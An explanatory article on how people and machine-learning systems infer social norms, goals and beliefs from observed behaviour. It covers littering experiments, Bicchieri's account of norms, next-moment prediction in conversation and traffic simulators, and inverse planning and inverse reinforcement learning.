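# Learning social norms and goals from observed human and machine behaviour

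## What is there to learn from watching others behave?

Observational learning means gaining knowledge or skill by watching others. Children pick up much of their language and manners this way, and so do adults who move to a new country. Engineers also build computer systems that learn by observation. They train a system on recordings of people driving, talking or moving about a room, so that it can predict what happens next or produce similar behaviour. Such a system can become accurate although nobody has specified what the people in the recordings wanted, what they believed or which rules applied to them. It is an open question how much of this the system infers from the recordings.

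Suppose a newcomer, perhaps a visitor from abroad or a machine with a camera, stands just inside the door of a café for an hour. Customers line up along the wall, order at the counter, carry their drinks to a table and put their cups on a trolley as they leave. They walk round a patch of floor near the counter that somebody has marked off with yellow tape.

Some of what the newcomer sees is habit, a regularity in what people do that nobody enforces. Most customers sit near the window in the morning, but no one minds if they sit elsewhere. The newcomer may also learn about goals. An agent is any person or machine that acts, and a goal is an outcome that its actions aim at. The woman who keeps leaning towards the glass case probably wants a cake. A belief is what an agent takes to be true, and it may be wrong. For example, a man tries the door of an occupied toilet because he thinks it is free.

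Watching others can also show what people are allowed to do. A social norm is a shared view of which behaviour is permitted, which people uphold by how they respond to violations. For example, walking past a queue to the counter is not permitted, and a newcomer who tries it will soon hear a cough or a remark. Both are sanctions, a term for any response that marks behaviour as a violation, from a frown to a penalty.

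The same movement can come from any of these sources. A customer who walks round the yellow tape may always take that route, want to pass the cakes, believe that the floor is wet, or think that customers should not walk there. The camera records the same detour in every case, and if 38 out of 40 customers make it, the count alone does not show which explanation is right. The explanations can also combine. Believing that the floor is wet leads a customer to avoid it only if he also wants not to slip.

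Customers who walk round the same patch of floor for different reasons can behave differently when circumstances change. If a waiter mentions that the floor is dry, the customer who feared slipping will walk straight across, while the customer who thinks the patch is off limits will still go round. An observer who has learned only that people go round has no basis for expecting the difference.

### What people do and what they ought to do

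Psychologists distinguish between descriptive norms, which are what most people do, and injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) pointed out that people easily confuse the two because what a group approves of is often what its members typically do. Their experiments on littering show that the two kinds of norm can influence behaviour in opposite ways.

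In the first, they watched 139 people return to their cars in a hospital parking garage. Each driver found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper, and there was no bin. The experimenters sometimes littered the floor beforehand and sometimes cleared it. In the littered garage 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. The gap was wider, 54% compared with 6%, among drivers who had just seen a stranger working for the experimenters throw down a handbill. An observer who counted actions in the littered garage after the stranger dropped his handbill would conclude that dropping paper is normal there, and in the descriptive sense it was. Cialdini and his co-authors relied on earlier research showing that Americans widely disapprove of littering; they did not ask these drivers.

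Even here, the reason for the behaviour is hard to infer. People might drop paper on a dirty floor because one more piece does little harm, or because they copy whoever they saw last. Cialdini and colleagues argued against both explanations because, in the clean garage, drivers who saw someone litter were less likely to litter (6%) than drivers who did not (14%). They proposed that the stranger's handbill drew attention to how clean everyone else had kept the place. But the difference was too small to be statistically reliable by itself. A second study, of 358 visitors to an amusement park, found a similar drop, from 18% on a clean path to 10% on a path with a single handbill, and that was not reliable either. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching chapter, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again mattered, but even one piece of litter could lead people to drop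 more. The evidence that surroundings affect behaviour looks solid, but the reason is less settled, even after three decades of work on an action that is easy to see and count.

Philosophers have tended to distinguish norms from shared habits by people's reasons for acting. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), observes that a purely behavioural account could not separate shared standards of fairness from the habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning. She brushes hers whether or not she expects others to brush theirs. She also notes that people in Pittsburgh expect one another to wear coats in winter, in that they would be surprised to see someone without one, but they wear coats because it is cold, not because of that expectation.

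With a norm, the expectations do the work. In the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, she defines a social norm by conditions on what people know, expect and prefer. A rule for a certain type of situation is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population

- knows that the rule exists and applies to situations of that type, and
- prefers to follow it on condition that (a) enough others follow it and (b) enough others think one ought to follow it, and may be ready to sanction those who don't.

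She calls the belief in (a) an empirical expectation and the belief in (b) a normative expectation. A customer in a queue waits her turn because she has seen others wait and because she supposes they think she ought to. If she lost either belief, for example on a morning when everybody was shoving, she would no longer want to wait. A norm can therefore exist while nobody is following it, since people may know the rule and be ready to keep it but have lost confidence that others will.

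The definition covers situations in which interests partly conflict and everyone could still gain from cooperating. Suppose that two customers reach the counter together, and that each can wait or push. Bicchieri ranks the outcomes of such an encounter differently according to a person's motive. In the café her rankings come out like this:

| Motive | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
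| Narrow self-interest | I push, you wait | Both wait | Both push | I wait, you push |
| Benevolence | Both wait | Both push | I wait, you push | I push, you wait |
| Following a norm | Both wait | Both push | I push, you wait | I wait, you push |

The self-interested customer does better by pushing, whatever the other customer does. The norm follower does best by doing what the other does, so her choice depends on what she expects the other to do. The benevolent customer and the norm follower differ only in the last two columns, which we can't learn from watching two people who both wait. To tell them apart, Bicchieri proposes an experiment in which a person must choose between taking advantage and being taken advantage of, a choice customers in a café seldom face.

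Many norms are also hard to learn by watching because they forbid things, and where a prohibition works, the forbidden act does not occur. Bicchieri notes that the act's absence could be due to the prohibition or to something else, and that an observer cannot tell which from behaviour alone. Nobody in the café stands on the tables or sits under them, but someone watching for an hour could not tell whether anyone would object to either. She also cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had a norm of returning favours. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, which means the norm affected their behaviour by making them avoid occasions for following it.

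Sanctions can help an observer learn norms because they are visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as typically appearing in regular behaviour that social pressure maintains, with enforcement ranging from body language and gossip to ostracism and violence. On that account, a person entering a community must notice which behaviour a norm governs and then infer the rule. Children do much of this without deliberate teaching. The same encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011) attributes a related view to Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, who distinguish norms from other shared practices by accountability, meaning that people may praise or blame each other over them.

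Bicchieri does not treat sanctions as essential. In her view a social norm "may not be enforced at all", since some people comply simply because they find others' expectations reasonable. This disagreement matters to an observer because expectations can't be seen directly, which makes a definition based on sanctions easier to apply to a recording. But that definition works worst for the norms people accept most fully, because few people break them and sanctions are therefore rare. Researchers who study animals face a harder version of the problem because they cannot ask their subjects anything, and Fitzpatrick (2026), in *Animal Normativity*, counts how to identify social norms empirically among the key issues in that field.

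The words "expect" and "should" can each express either a prediction or a norm. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, contrast normative expectations about what people should do with statistical expectations about what they will do. When a regular customer fails to appear at nine, the newcomer's forecast was wrong. When a customer jumps the queue, the forecast may also have been wrong, but people blame the customer. They add that norms usually depend on context (hitting someone is fine in a boxing match), so a rule learned in one place may not apply in another.

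Knowing that something is forbidden also doesn't settle what to do about it. In *Moral Learning*, Nichols (2026) distinguishes thinking that people shouldn't do something from thinking that one is required to stop them. A café customer may disapprove of queue-jumping but have no duty to intervene, while the manager may have one. Researchers disagree about how people come to make such distinctions. Nichols sets out accounts based on learned associations, an innate moral faculty and statistical inference, and treats testimony, or being told, separately. All of them assume that the learner starts with some capacities. An infant, unlike a camera, is sensitive to signs of distress in others, for example.

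### Models, forecasts and classifiers

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that uses adjustable numbers to turn an input into an output. Training data are the examples a computer uses to set those numbers, such as recordings of a thousand visits to the café. During training, the computer runs the examples through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error.

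A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome instead of naming one. For a customer two steps from the tape, a model might output 0.90 for passing on the left, 0.07 for passing on the right and 0.03 for walking straight across. A single forecast can be right or wrong only if it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. Over many forecasts, however, outcomes given a probability of 0.90 should happen about nine times in ten. A classifier is a model that labels its inputs. Given a clip of someone behind the counter, it outputs "staff" or "customer", or a probability for each.

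Next-moment prediction means training a model, called a predictor, to assign probabilities to what happens in the next short step of an interaction, given what has happened so far. One hope is that this task forces predictors to learn the hidden causes of behaviour. Suppose there is no tape, and a cleaner mops the patch and leaves. Of the next 100 customers, 50 saw the mopping. The patch is avoided by 45 of those 50, who walk round it, and by 5 of the other 50. A model that doesn't track who saw the cleaner can do no better than forecast a 0.5 probability of walking round the patch for every customer. A model that does can forecast 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second, with much smaller error. Because training reduces error, it favours an internal record of who saw what, which begins to look like a representation of belief.

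If the tape is put back, nearly everyone goes round it, whether or not they saw the cleaner. A record of who saw the cleaner then doesn't improve the model's predictions, because the rule that people go round tape works just as well. So whether a model learns about beliefs, goals and norms by predicting behaviour depends on how often the recordings include situations where a simpler cue fails.

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, places beliefs, goals and norms among the "laws of the social world" that a model of social life has to follow. It separates a predictor of single steps from a simulator, which strings many steps together and can show how events would unfold if somebody acted differently. It also describes an intensifying debate over whether large models that generate text or video simulate the world or merely produce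 plausible output. The café newcomer can likewise know that the next customer will probably go round the patch without knowing what would happen if the newcomer walked across it.

The other idea is to check how closely a system trained on the recordings can imitate real behaviour. The system generates new scenes in which invented customers order, queue and leave. A discriminator, which is a classifier trained to tell real behaviour from generated behaviour, is then tested on scenes it has not seen before. If it does no better than chance, it cannot distinguish the generated customers from real ones. This is a useful test of likeness, but it does not show whether the behaviour is acceptable, because real people also break rules. If two in a hundred customers jump the queue in the recordings, a system that reproduces this rate is faithful to the café, and the discriminator will find no difference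 in how often customers jump the queue.

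## How is a system trained to predict the next moment of an interaction?

A recorded conversation contains several simultaneous streams, such as voices, head and hand positions, the direction of each person's gaze and perhaps a transcript. Before a computer can learn from the recording, engineers cut all the streams at the same points in time, so that each step contains what everyone did in a fraction of a second. The two conversational systems described below use steps of 80 and 200 milliseconds.

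Each step then has to be turned into numbers. It can be represented as a vector, which is a list of measurements such as the angle of the head and the height of each hand, or as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Movement has no ready-made units like the words in text, so software sorts short stretches of recorded movement into groups of similar ones and numbers the groups. A nod might become token 812. To predict a movement, the model then only has to give a probability to each entry in the vocabulary, much like choosing among the answers to a multiple-choice question.

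The model receives the steps so far and assigns probabilities to what each participant will do in the next one. The computer checks the recording and calculates a loss, a number that measures how badly the forecast did. The usual choice, cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Suppose that a woman in the café is telling a friend about her holiday:

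| What she does next | Probability the model gave it | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Continues speaking | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Pauses | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Yields the turn to her friend | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The computer then adjusts the model slightly, so that it would have given what happened a higher probability, and moves on. Over a whole recording the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\log p(x_t^i \mid x_{<t},\, c)$$

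where $x_t^i$ is what participant $i$ does at step $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything that everybody did before, and $c$ is the setting, such as a floor plan or a road map. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, use a loss of this form to train simulated road users.

Nobody has to label the training data, because the recording already shows what happened next. This makes much more of the data usable. In *Social Processes* (Jučas and Raman, 2025), researchers could extract only 200 examples of somebody leaving a group from 90 minutes of people mingling, whereas a model that predicts everyone's next movements can use all 90 minutes.

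The logarithm penalises overconfidence. If the woman reaches the same point in 100 stories, and continues in 70, pauses in 20 and yields in 10, the forecast in the table has an average loss of 0.80. A model that gave 0.98 to continuing and 0.01 to each alternative would average 1.40, and one that gave each outcome a third would average 1.10. A model can't average less than 0.80 unless its forecast varies between stories, which requires a cue that distinguishes them, perhaps that she looks at her friend when she is about to yield.

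For the customers who may or may not have seen the cleaner mop the floor, forecasting 0.5 for everyone gives an average loss of 0.69 per customer. A model that tracks who saw the mopping can reduce this to 0.33. But if only one step in a thousand depends on who saw what, the average loss over the whole recording falls by less than 0.0004. The model can therefore gain far more from predicting ordinary walking a little better than from tracking what people have seen.

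### Predicting everyone together

Suppose the two friends fall silent at the same moment, and in the recordings exactly one of them always speaks next, with either equally likely. A forecast that each person has a 0.5 chance of speaking is correct for each taken separately. But a system that draws their next moves separately from those forecasts will make both talk at once a quarter of the time and leave both silent another quarter. The separate forecasts give each real outcome a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. A joint forecast, with 0.5 on "she speaks and he listens" and 0.5 on the reverse, has a loss of 0.69.

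Jučas and Raman argue that models should forecast the people in a conversation jointly, because people keep a conversation going by adjusting to each other. Their models draw a random vector to represent the group, and every member's forecast depends on it. *DyaPlex* (Nagano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts both partners' movements into a single sequence, so that the model predicts one partner's movement and then uses it to predict the other's. The traffic models of Pei and colleagues forecast road users separately within each step and let them react to one another in the next. Forecasting separately does little harm when steps are short, since two simulated speakers who start talking at the same time can notice and stop, as people do.

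Scoring predictions for each road user separately may not show whether a model got several of them right in the same simulated future. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) therefore distinguishes joint error, which measures this, from an average of individual errors.

### Why averages can be implausible

Some models output a single best guess instead of probabilities, and engineers often train them to minimise squared error, the square of the distance between the guess and what happened. Say that half the café's customers pass one metre to the left of the centre of the taped patch and half pass one metre to the right. Guessing "left" gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Guessing the centre always gives 1. Training therefore favours predicting the midpoint of the two routes, a path straight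 over the tape that nobody in the recordings took.

A probabilistic model can assign a probability of 0.5 to each side and none to the middle, if its forecasts can represent more than one separate likely outcome. A distribution over tokens can represent any number of them, but a bell curve has only one peak, and the curve that best fits these customers peaks on the tape.

Jučas and Raman encountered this with artificial data on glances. In their recordings, a head starts to sweep across the room and either completes the sweep or stops partway. The two kinds of glance look identical in the part the model observes. All the models they compared produced bell curves centred between the two futures. When their own model also received other glances of the same kind as context, it identified the kind and predicted the rest almost perfectly.

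Jučas and Raman then set the model's internal variable to values between those it had used for the two kinds of glance. The model generated head movements that slowed down without stopping, which they took as a sign that it had learned a useful representation. But the training data contained no such glances, so the result could be another case of the averaging problem. Engineers can also discourage such blends by adding a loss from a discriminator.

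### From a haggling game to continuous conversation

*Towards Social Artificial Intelligence* (Joo, Simon and colleagues, 2019) proposes treating social behaviour as a prediction problem, in which a model predicts what a person does next from the signals she receives from others and her own past behaviour. Researchers then don't have to annotate what each gesture means. The team recorded 120 people in about 180 rounds of a one-minute haggling game, in which two sellers tried to persuade a buyer to choose their product and the successful seller won $5. They used a studio with more than 500 camera views to reconstruct everyone's face and body in three dimensions.

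The proposal was to predict the next step, but the experiments took on the simpler task of estimating what one seller was doing from what the others were doing at the same time. When given the rival seller's face, a model correctly identified whether the seller was speaking in 80% of cases. Accuracy was 89% from her own face, 73% from her own body and 50%, which is chance, from the face of somebody in an unrelated round. Joo and colleagues attributed the link between the sellers to turn-taking, and mouth opening was the most important signal. A rule as crude as "if his mouth is moving, she is probably quiet" might achieve much of this accuracy without representing anything about whether interrupting is acceptable.

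Body movement was harder to predict. The best trained model had an error of 8.31 cm per joint, which was worse than the 7.83 cm for a fixed average pose. Joo and colleagues thought that some of their models' movements looked natural and that the measure could not capture this. Scoring by distance favoured the average pose, even though it meant that the seller never moved.

The same person also behaves differently in different groups. *Social Processes* (2021), by Raman, Hung and Loog, dealt with this by giving the model earlier stretches of a group's conversation before asking for a forecast, so that it could adapt to a group it had not met in training. In the later paper of the same name, Jučas and Raman tested how far such adaptation goes. They simulated five people standing in a circle and trained one model on each of three kinds of group:

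- groups in which the turn always passed to the left, or always to the right
- groups in which it passed to the left or right at random
- groups in which anybody could speak next.

Jučas and Raman tested all three models on groups in which one person spoke every second turn. The models trained on the two more restricted kinds of conversation kept predicting the patterns they were trained on, with losses of 357 and 155. The model trained on the least restricted conversations had a loss of 65. It identified the dominant speaker from the earlier turns, but gave that person the highest probability at every step, even when someone else was due to speak. Jučas and Raman conclude that their models can interpolate between familiar kinds of behaviour but have difficulty extrapolating beyond them. That would be a serious limitation for a newcomer, who often has to learn a rule that applies only locally.

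Many voice assistants use a separate component to decide when the user has finished speaking, and the main model responds only then. By 2026, companies were building systems that listen and respond continuously, including a model that Thinking Machines Lab announced in May. The company's *Interaction Models* describes how the model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of text, audio or video and generating 200 milliseconds of output. The sequence the model works from therefore includes silences, overlaps and interruptions.

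In the company's own tests, the model took its turn after an average delay of 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.57 for the fastest competitor it listed, a version of Google's Gemini. The company also reported that the model scored 77.8 on a test of how models handle interruptions, background speech and brief signals such as "mm-hm", while the next best scored 54.3. On questions about video, the model scored 54.0, behind several competitors, the best of which scored 59.0. The interruption test uses prerecorded audio, so it cannot measure how a user would react to the model.

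As Thinking Machines Lab describes it, the model predicts its own text and speech. Anticipating the user would probably help with that, but the description does not mention any training to forecast what the user will do. DyaPlex, from NVIDIA and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, does learn to predict both partners' movements. To build it, Nagano and colleagues kept an existing speech model unchanged and trained a second model to generate movement alongside it. The training data came from a collection of about 4,000 hours of two-person conversations. Each 80-millisecond step has, for each partner, 22 movement tokens and a marker showing whose they are, for a total of 46 tokens.

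To check whether the partner's movement mattered, the researchers trained a version of DyaPlex that did not receive it. They measured how far the generated pairs of movements, taken as a whole, differed from real pairs, so lower scores are better. The full model scored 7.3 and the version without the partner's movement scored 41. Real movement taken from a randomly chosen recording scored 33, which suggests that the measure reflects whether two people are responding to each other. In a study with 32 participants, viewers preferred DyaPlex to real movement 29.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. They preferred it to a competing system 97.5% of the time, but that system had largely frozen when the researchers retrained it. All these results come from DyaPlex's developers, who tested it with real speech from both partners and real movement from the human partner.

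DyaPlex's movement model uses at most about the last seven seconds of an interaction, and to run in real time it keeps only 1.8 seconds of movement in memory. That is long enough to return a nod, but far too short to keep a record of who was present for an earlier event, such as the cleaner mopping the floor.

Mazumdar, Park and colleagues at NVIDIA and the company David AI, including some of DyaPlex's makers, built *VideoFDB*, a test for conversational systems. It contains 237 clips from real video calls, covering 11 kinds of event in which nonverbal behaviour or timing matters. In one example, a speaker pauses for 1.5 seconds in the middle of a question. Judging by the audio alone, this could be the end of her turn, but the video helps to show that she is still thinking. A language model scores each response from 0 to 5 against written criteria, which specify whether the system should wait,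 carry on or yield.

Mazumdar and colleagues report that current systems mostly ignore video unless someone asks about it. Some responded to a facial expression by describing it. Systems that produce speech and then animate a face to match lagged 2.8 to 3.5 seconds behind people and could not nod while the user was talking. Unlike a prediction loss, these scores measure whether a response is appropriate, so a common response can still score low. However, the researchers set the standard themselves, and the language model that applies it works partly from transcripts and captions.

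### Traffic as a language

Traffic simulation provides the most direct contest between models of this kind. Developers want to test self-driving cars among simulated road users who react to them. One developer, Waymo, has released about 487,000 recorded scenes for training, each 9.1 seconds long. Given a map and about one second of a new scene, a model must generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 road users in each. Many of the leading models turn short movements into tokens and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts words.

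Waymo's realism score measures how probable the recorded future is according to the simulator. Nobody can calculate this exactly for so many road users, so Waymo estimates it from histograms of the simulated versions, as *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains. It does this separately for features such as speed and distance to the nearest object, then takes a weighted average. Collisions and leaving the road each count for 25% of the total, and running red lights counts for 5%. The official score covers only selected road users, so the same paper also counts collisions and traffic violations among all moving road users.

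Pei and colleagues reported a score of 0.7858 for their model, SMART-R1, which put it first when they submitted it in 2025. The eight methods they compared ranged only from 0.7814 to 0.7858. Waymo announces no formal contest for 2026 on its *Challenges* page, but it keeps the leaderboards open and still uses the 2025 version of the score, so newer entries can overtake SMART-R1 on the same measure.

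The red-light scores are the most telling result for the study of norms. Pei and colleagues' model scored 0.9809 after training on prediction alone and 0.9817 after all the later stages. The scores measure how closely the model matched real drivers, not the share of drivers who stopped, so prediction accounted for almost all of the match. This was possible because drivers rarely run red lights. For the same reason, a model with a rule about red lights would score nearly the same as one that merely reproduced a common habit.

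### Where training goes beyond prediction

A system that behaves well may have learned to do so from the recordings or from something its makers added. These additions differ a good deal between the systems in this section.

| System | What it learns to predict from recordings | What else goes into training |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling models (Joo and colleagues) | One seller's current behaviour from the others' | No separate reward stage |
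| Social Processes (Jučas and Raman) | The group's future behaviour | Penalties for errors in position, direction and who is speaking |
| DyaPlex (Nagano and colleagues) | Both partners' movement tokens | A small penalty for misjudging who is speaking, and a speech model trained beforehand |
| Interaction model (Thinking Machines Lab) | Its own text and speech, with training data and full objective undisclosed | Examples of refusals, some in synthetic speech |
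| SMART-R1 (Pei and colleagues) | Every road user's next movement token | Practice on its own output, and a reward |

The additions to Social Processes and DyaPlex still compare the model's output with what people did, so they stay close to prediction. SMART-R1 moves further from prediction. After the prediction stage, it is trained on scenes it generates, because small errors build up when a model runs on its own output. This training steers it back towards the recorded paths. A reward stage then generates complete scenes and scores them with Waymo's own realism measure. Scores above 0.77 make the model more likely to repeat what it did, and lower scores make it less likely. A penalty stops it from moving too far from the earlier model, and a final round of training on its own scenes brings it back towards the data.

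In a test on a small part of the data, the reward stage raised the realism score, the measure the model was being trained on, from 0.7734 to 0.7740. But the model's best prediction got slightly worse, as the distance between the recorded paths and the closest simulated ones grew by nearly 2%. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) fine-tunes models of the same family in a similar way. *RLFTSim* (2026) also trains on the realism score and can add a reward for reaching a chosen destination. When a simulated driver has been rewarded for heading to that destination, its behaviour is little evidence of whether a model learns what drivers want by watching traffic.

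The same caution applies to manners in conversation. Thinking Machines Lab generated spoken examples to teach its model to refuse certain requests in natural language. If the model refuses politely, it may have learned this from recordings of people doing so or from these generated examples.

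## How can goals and beliefs be worked out from actions?

The predictors described so far learn from recordings without assuming anything about why people act. In inverse planning, an observer assumes that people plan, at least roughly, by choosing actions that are likely to achieve their goals, given what they believe. The observer then looks for the goals and beliefs that would make people's actions sensible.

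A customer gets up from a table in the middle of the café. He may be heading for the counter or the exit, and before he moves the newcomer gives each a probability of 0.5. Someone who wants the counter steps towards it with probability 0.8. Someone who wants the exit takes the same step with probability 0.3, perhaps to get round a chair. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It multiplies the initial probability of each goal by the probability of the observed actions under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After two steps towards the counter, the probability that he wants the counter is

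$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^2}{0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^2} = \frac{0.320}{0.365} \approx 0.88$$

The figures of 0.8 and 0.3 can come from a model of planning. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, used simple mazes in which every move has a small cost until the agent reaches its goal. A computer works out the expected cost of reaching the goal after each possible move, and then assigns probabilities to the moves:

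$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the agent's position, $a$ is a move, $g$ is the goal and $Q_g(s,a)$ is minus the expected cost. $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best move. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent moves at random and the observer learns nothing by watching. If the customer's only options are a step towards the counter and a step towards the exit, doubling $\beta$ changes the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.94 and 0.16. The same two steps then give the counter a probability of 0.97, so the conclusion depends on how reliably the observer assumes people pick the best move.

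### When the customer may be mistaken

The agents in those mazes could see everything, so Baker and colleagues did not have to model false beliefs, but customers in a café can be wrong. Suppose the staff moved the counter beside the exit overnight, and half the customers know. The newcomer, who also knows, watches a customer take two steps towards the old spot.

| What he wants and believes | Probability before | Probability of the two steps | Probability after |
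|---|---|---|---|
| To order, and thinks the counter is in its old place | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| To order, and knows that it has moved | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| To leave, and thinks the counter is in its old place | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| To leave, and knows that it has moved | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Adding up the rows gives a probability of 0.80 that he wants to order and, separately, 0.80 that he is mistaken about the counter. An observer who assumed that everyone knew about the move would still put the probability that he wants to order at 0.5, because the counter and the exit now lie in the same direction.

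The newcomer has to work out the goal and the belief together, because each depends on the other. If it turns out that this customer helped carry the counter, the probability that he wants to order falls from 0.80 to 0.50. A single action can also be evidence for both a belief and a preference. In an example from *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), Alice walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. Observers infer that she knew the Mexican truck was there and that she prefers its food.

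### From a goal to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea from a short list of goals to a reward function, which scores each situation or action by how much the agent wants it. For a café customer, the cake might be worth 5, each step −0.1 and slipping on a wet floor −3. The method starts from a policy, a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares this to how economists infer preferences from people's choices.

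A reward function can be more useful than a copy of the behaviour because it carries over to new surroundings. If the café moves the cake cabinet, a system that has copied the customer's route will go to the wrong place, while one that has inferred that he wants cake can plan a new route. The reward function has to be right if the aim is to understand people, but Skalse and Abate point out that an engineer who only wants to imitate them can accept one that misdescribes their intentions, as long as it helps to reproduce what they do.

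### Why behaviour does not settle the answer

Some of the uncertainty is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences. A more serious problem is that different preferences can lead to the same best action, as with the customers who walk round the yellow tape for different reasons.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a problem that remains even if the observer sees how a person would act in every situation. They split the explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the person's wants into actions, including any biases. If the observer doesn't know the planner, any reward function at all can fit any behaviour. Take a regular who always orders tea. Each of these explanations fits:

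- She likes tea and is good at getting what she likes.
- She hates tea and reliably does the opposite of what would please her.
- She wants nothing in particular, and orders tea regardless.
- She wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the last three, though most people would reject them as contrived. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour. The third and fourth contain hardly anything else, so they are among the shortest. The second reverses both the planner and the reward function, which adds little more than two minus signs.

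A realistic explanation must also specify the strength of each of a person's biases, which makes it longer. This step is an argument, not a proof, because nobody has formally defined a realistic explanation. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is very short.

The proof assumes that the observer knows the person's policy completely, so even a perfect predictor of behaviour couldn't choose between these explanations from behaviour alone. The choice makes no difference to forecasting, since the regular orders tea under all of them, but it matters to a waiter who wants to bring her something she will enjoy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the waiter does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes his choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

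In practice, researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they mostly choose well but make random slips, as in the formula with $\beta$. This assumption works badly when people repeat the same mistake. For example, a regular who knows that the counter has moved might still absent-mindedly set off towards the old spot five mornings in a row. By the earlier figures, each of these first steps has a probability of 0.3 if he wants to order and 0.8 if he wants to visit the bare wall. Even an observer who initially gave the wall a probability of 0.01 would now give it 0.58, mistaking the repeated error for a goal.

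### What narrows the choice

Watching people in more varied situations reduces some of the ambiguity. If the cakes move to the other side of the room, a customer who went round the tape to see them will change his route, but one who was avoiding a wet floor will not. Skalse and Abate describe a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues showing that combining information from several environments can narrow the range of possible reward functions. But that result assumes a known planner, so it does not help with the regular who may or may not hate tea.

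Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to rule out perverse explanations, an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about one another's goals, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Asking people about their values is not decisive, because their answers can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

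The process that produced an action is also evidence of the agent's goals and beliefs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and believe, from the odds, that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. These two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could find out whether she calculated the odds from her cards or from Bob's manner. But they would have to know what the program's variables stand for, and the same difficulty arises for a human brain.

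Researchers can also use more accurate models of human error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides this work into adding details by hand and learning the model of behaviour from data. Details added by hand include people's tendency to overvalue immediate rewards and their attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate report that learning the model separately from the reward function has proved difficult in practice, and that learning the two together allows degenerate solutions. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. No model will be completely accurate, so it matters how much error the method can tolerate.

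### How well does it match human judgement?

Researchers often test inverse planning by comparing its conclusions with people's, since people share many of the assumptions that make goals inferable. Baker and colleagues showed participants animations of agents moving through mazes. In three experiments, participants judged an agent's goal as it moved, judged it afterwards, or predicted what it would do next. The researchers compared versions of their model in which goals could change midway or include errands along the route. They concluded that people's judgements fitted approximately rational inference, at least in these simple mazes.

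Later work added goals that concern other people. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, modelled how an observer can tell that one agent is helping or hindering another, for instance in climbing a hill. The main step is to make one agent's reward depend on the other's. In *PHASE* (2021), by Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, the reward for agent $i$ is

$$R_i = (1-|\alpha|)\,R(g_i) + \alpha\,R(g_j) - \text{cost of acting}$$

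where $g_i$ is its own goal and $g_j$ is the other agent's. If $\alpha$ is 1, agent $i$ helps, if it is −1, agent $i$ hinders, and if it is 0, agent $i$ pursues its own goal.

PHASE is a set of 500 short animations in which two shapes with limited vision move around, push objects and sometimes get in each other's way. Netanyahu and colleagues generated them by giving each shape a goal and a planner, so the right answers are known. Their inverse planner, SIMPLE, estimates the shapes' goals, relationship and strengths, simulates the animation that would result, and revises its estimate where the simulation differs most from the video. On 100 test videos, it identified 87% of goals and 88% of relationships. Two neural networks trained on other videos from the set identified 41% and 49% of goals, and 77% and 61% of relationships. Human viewers identified 97% of goals and 99% of relationships.

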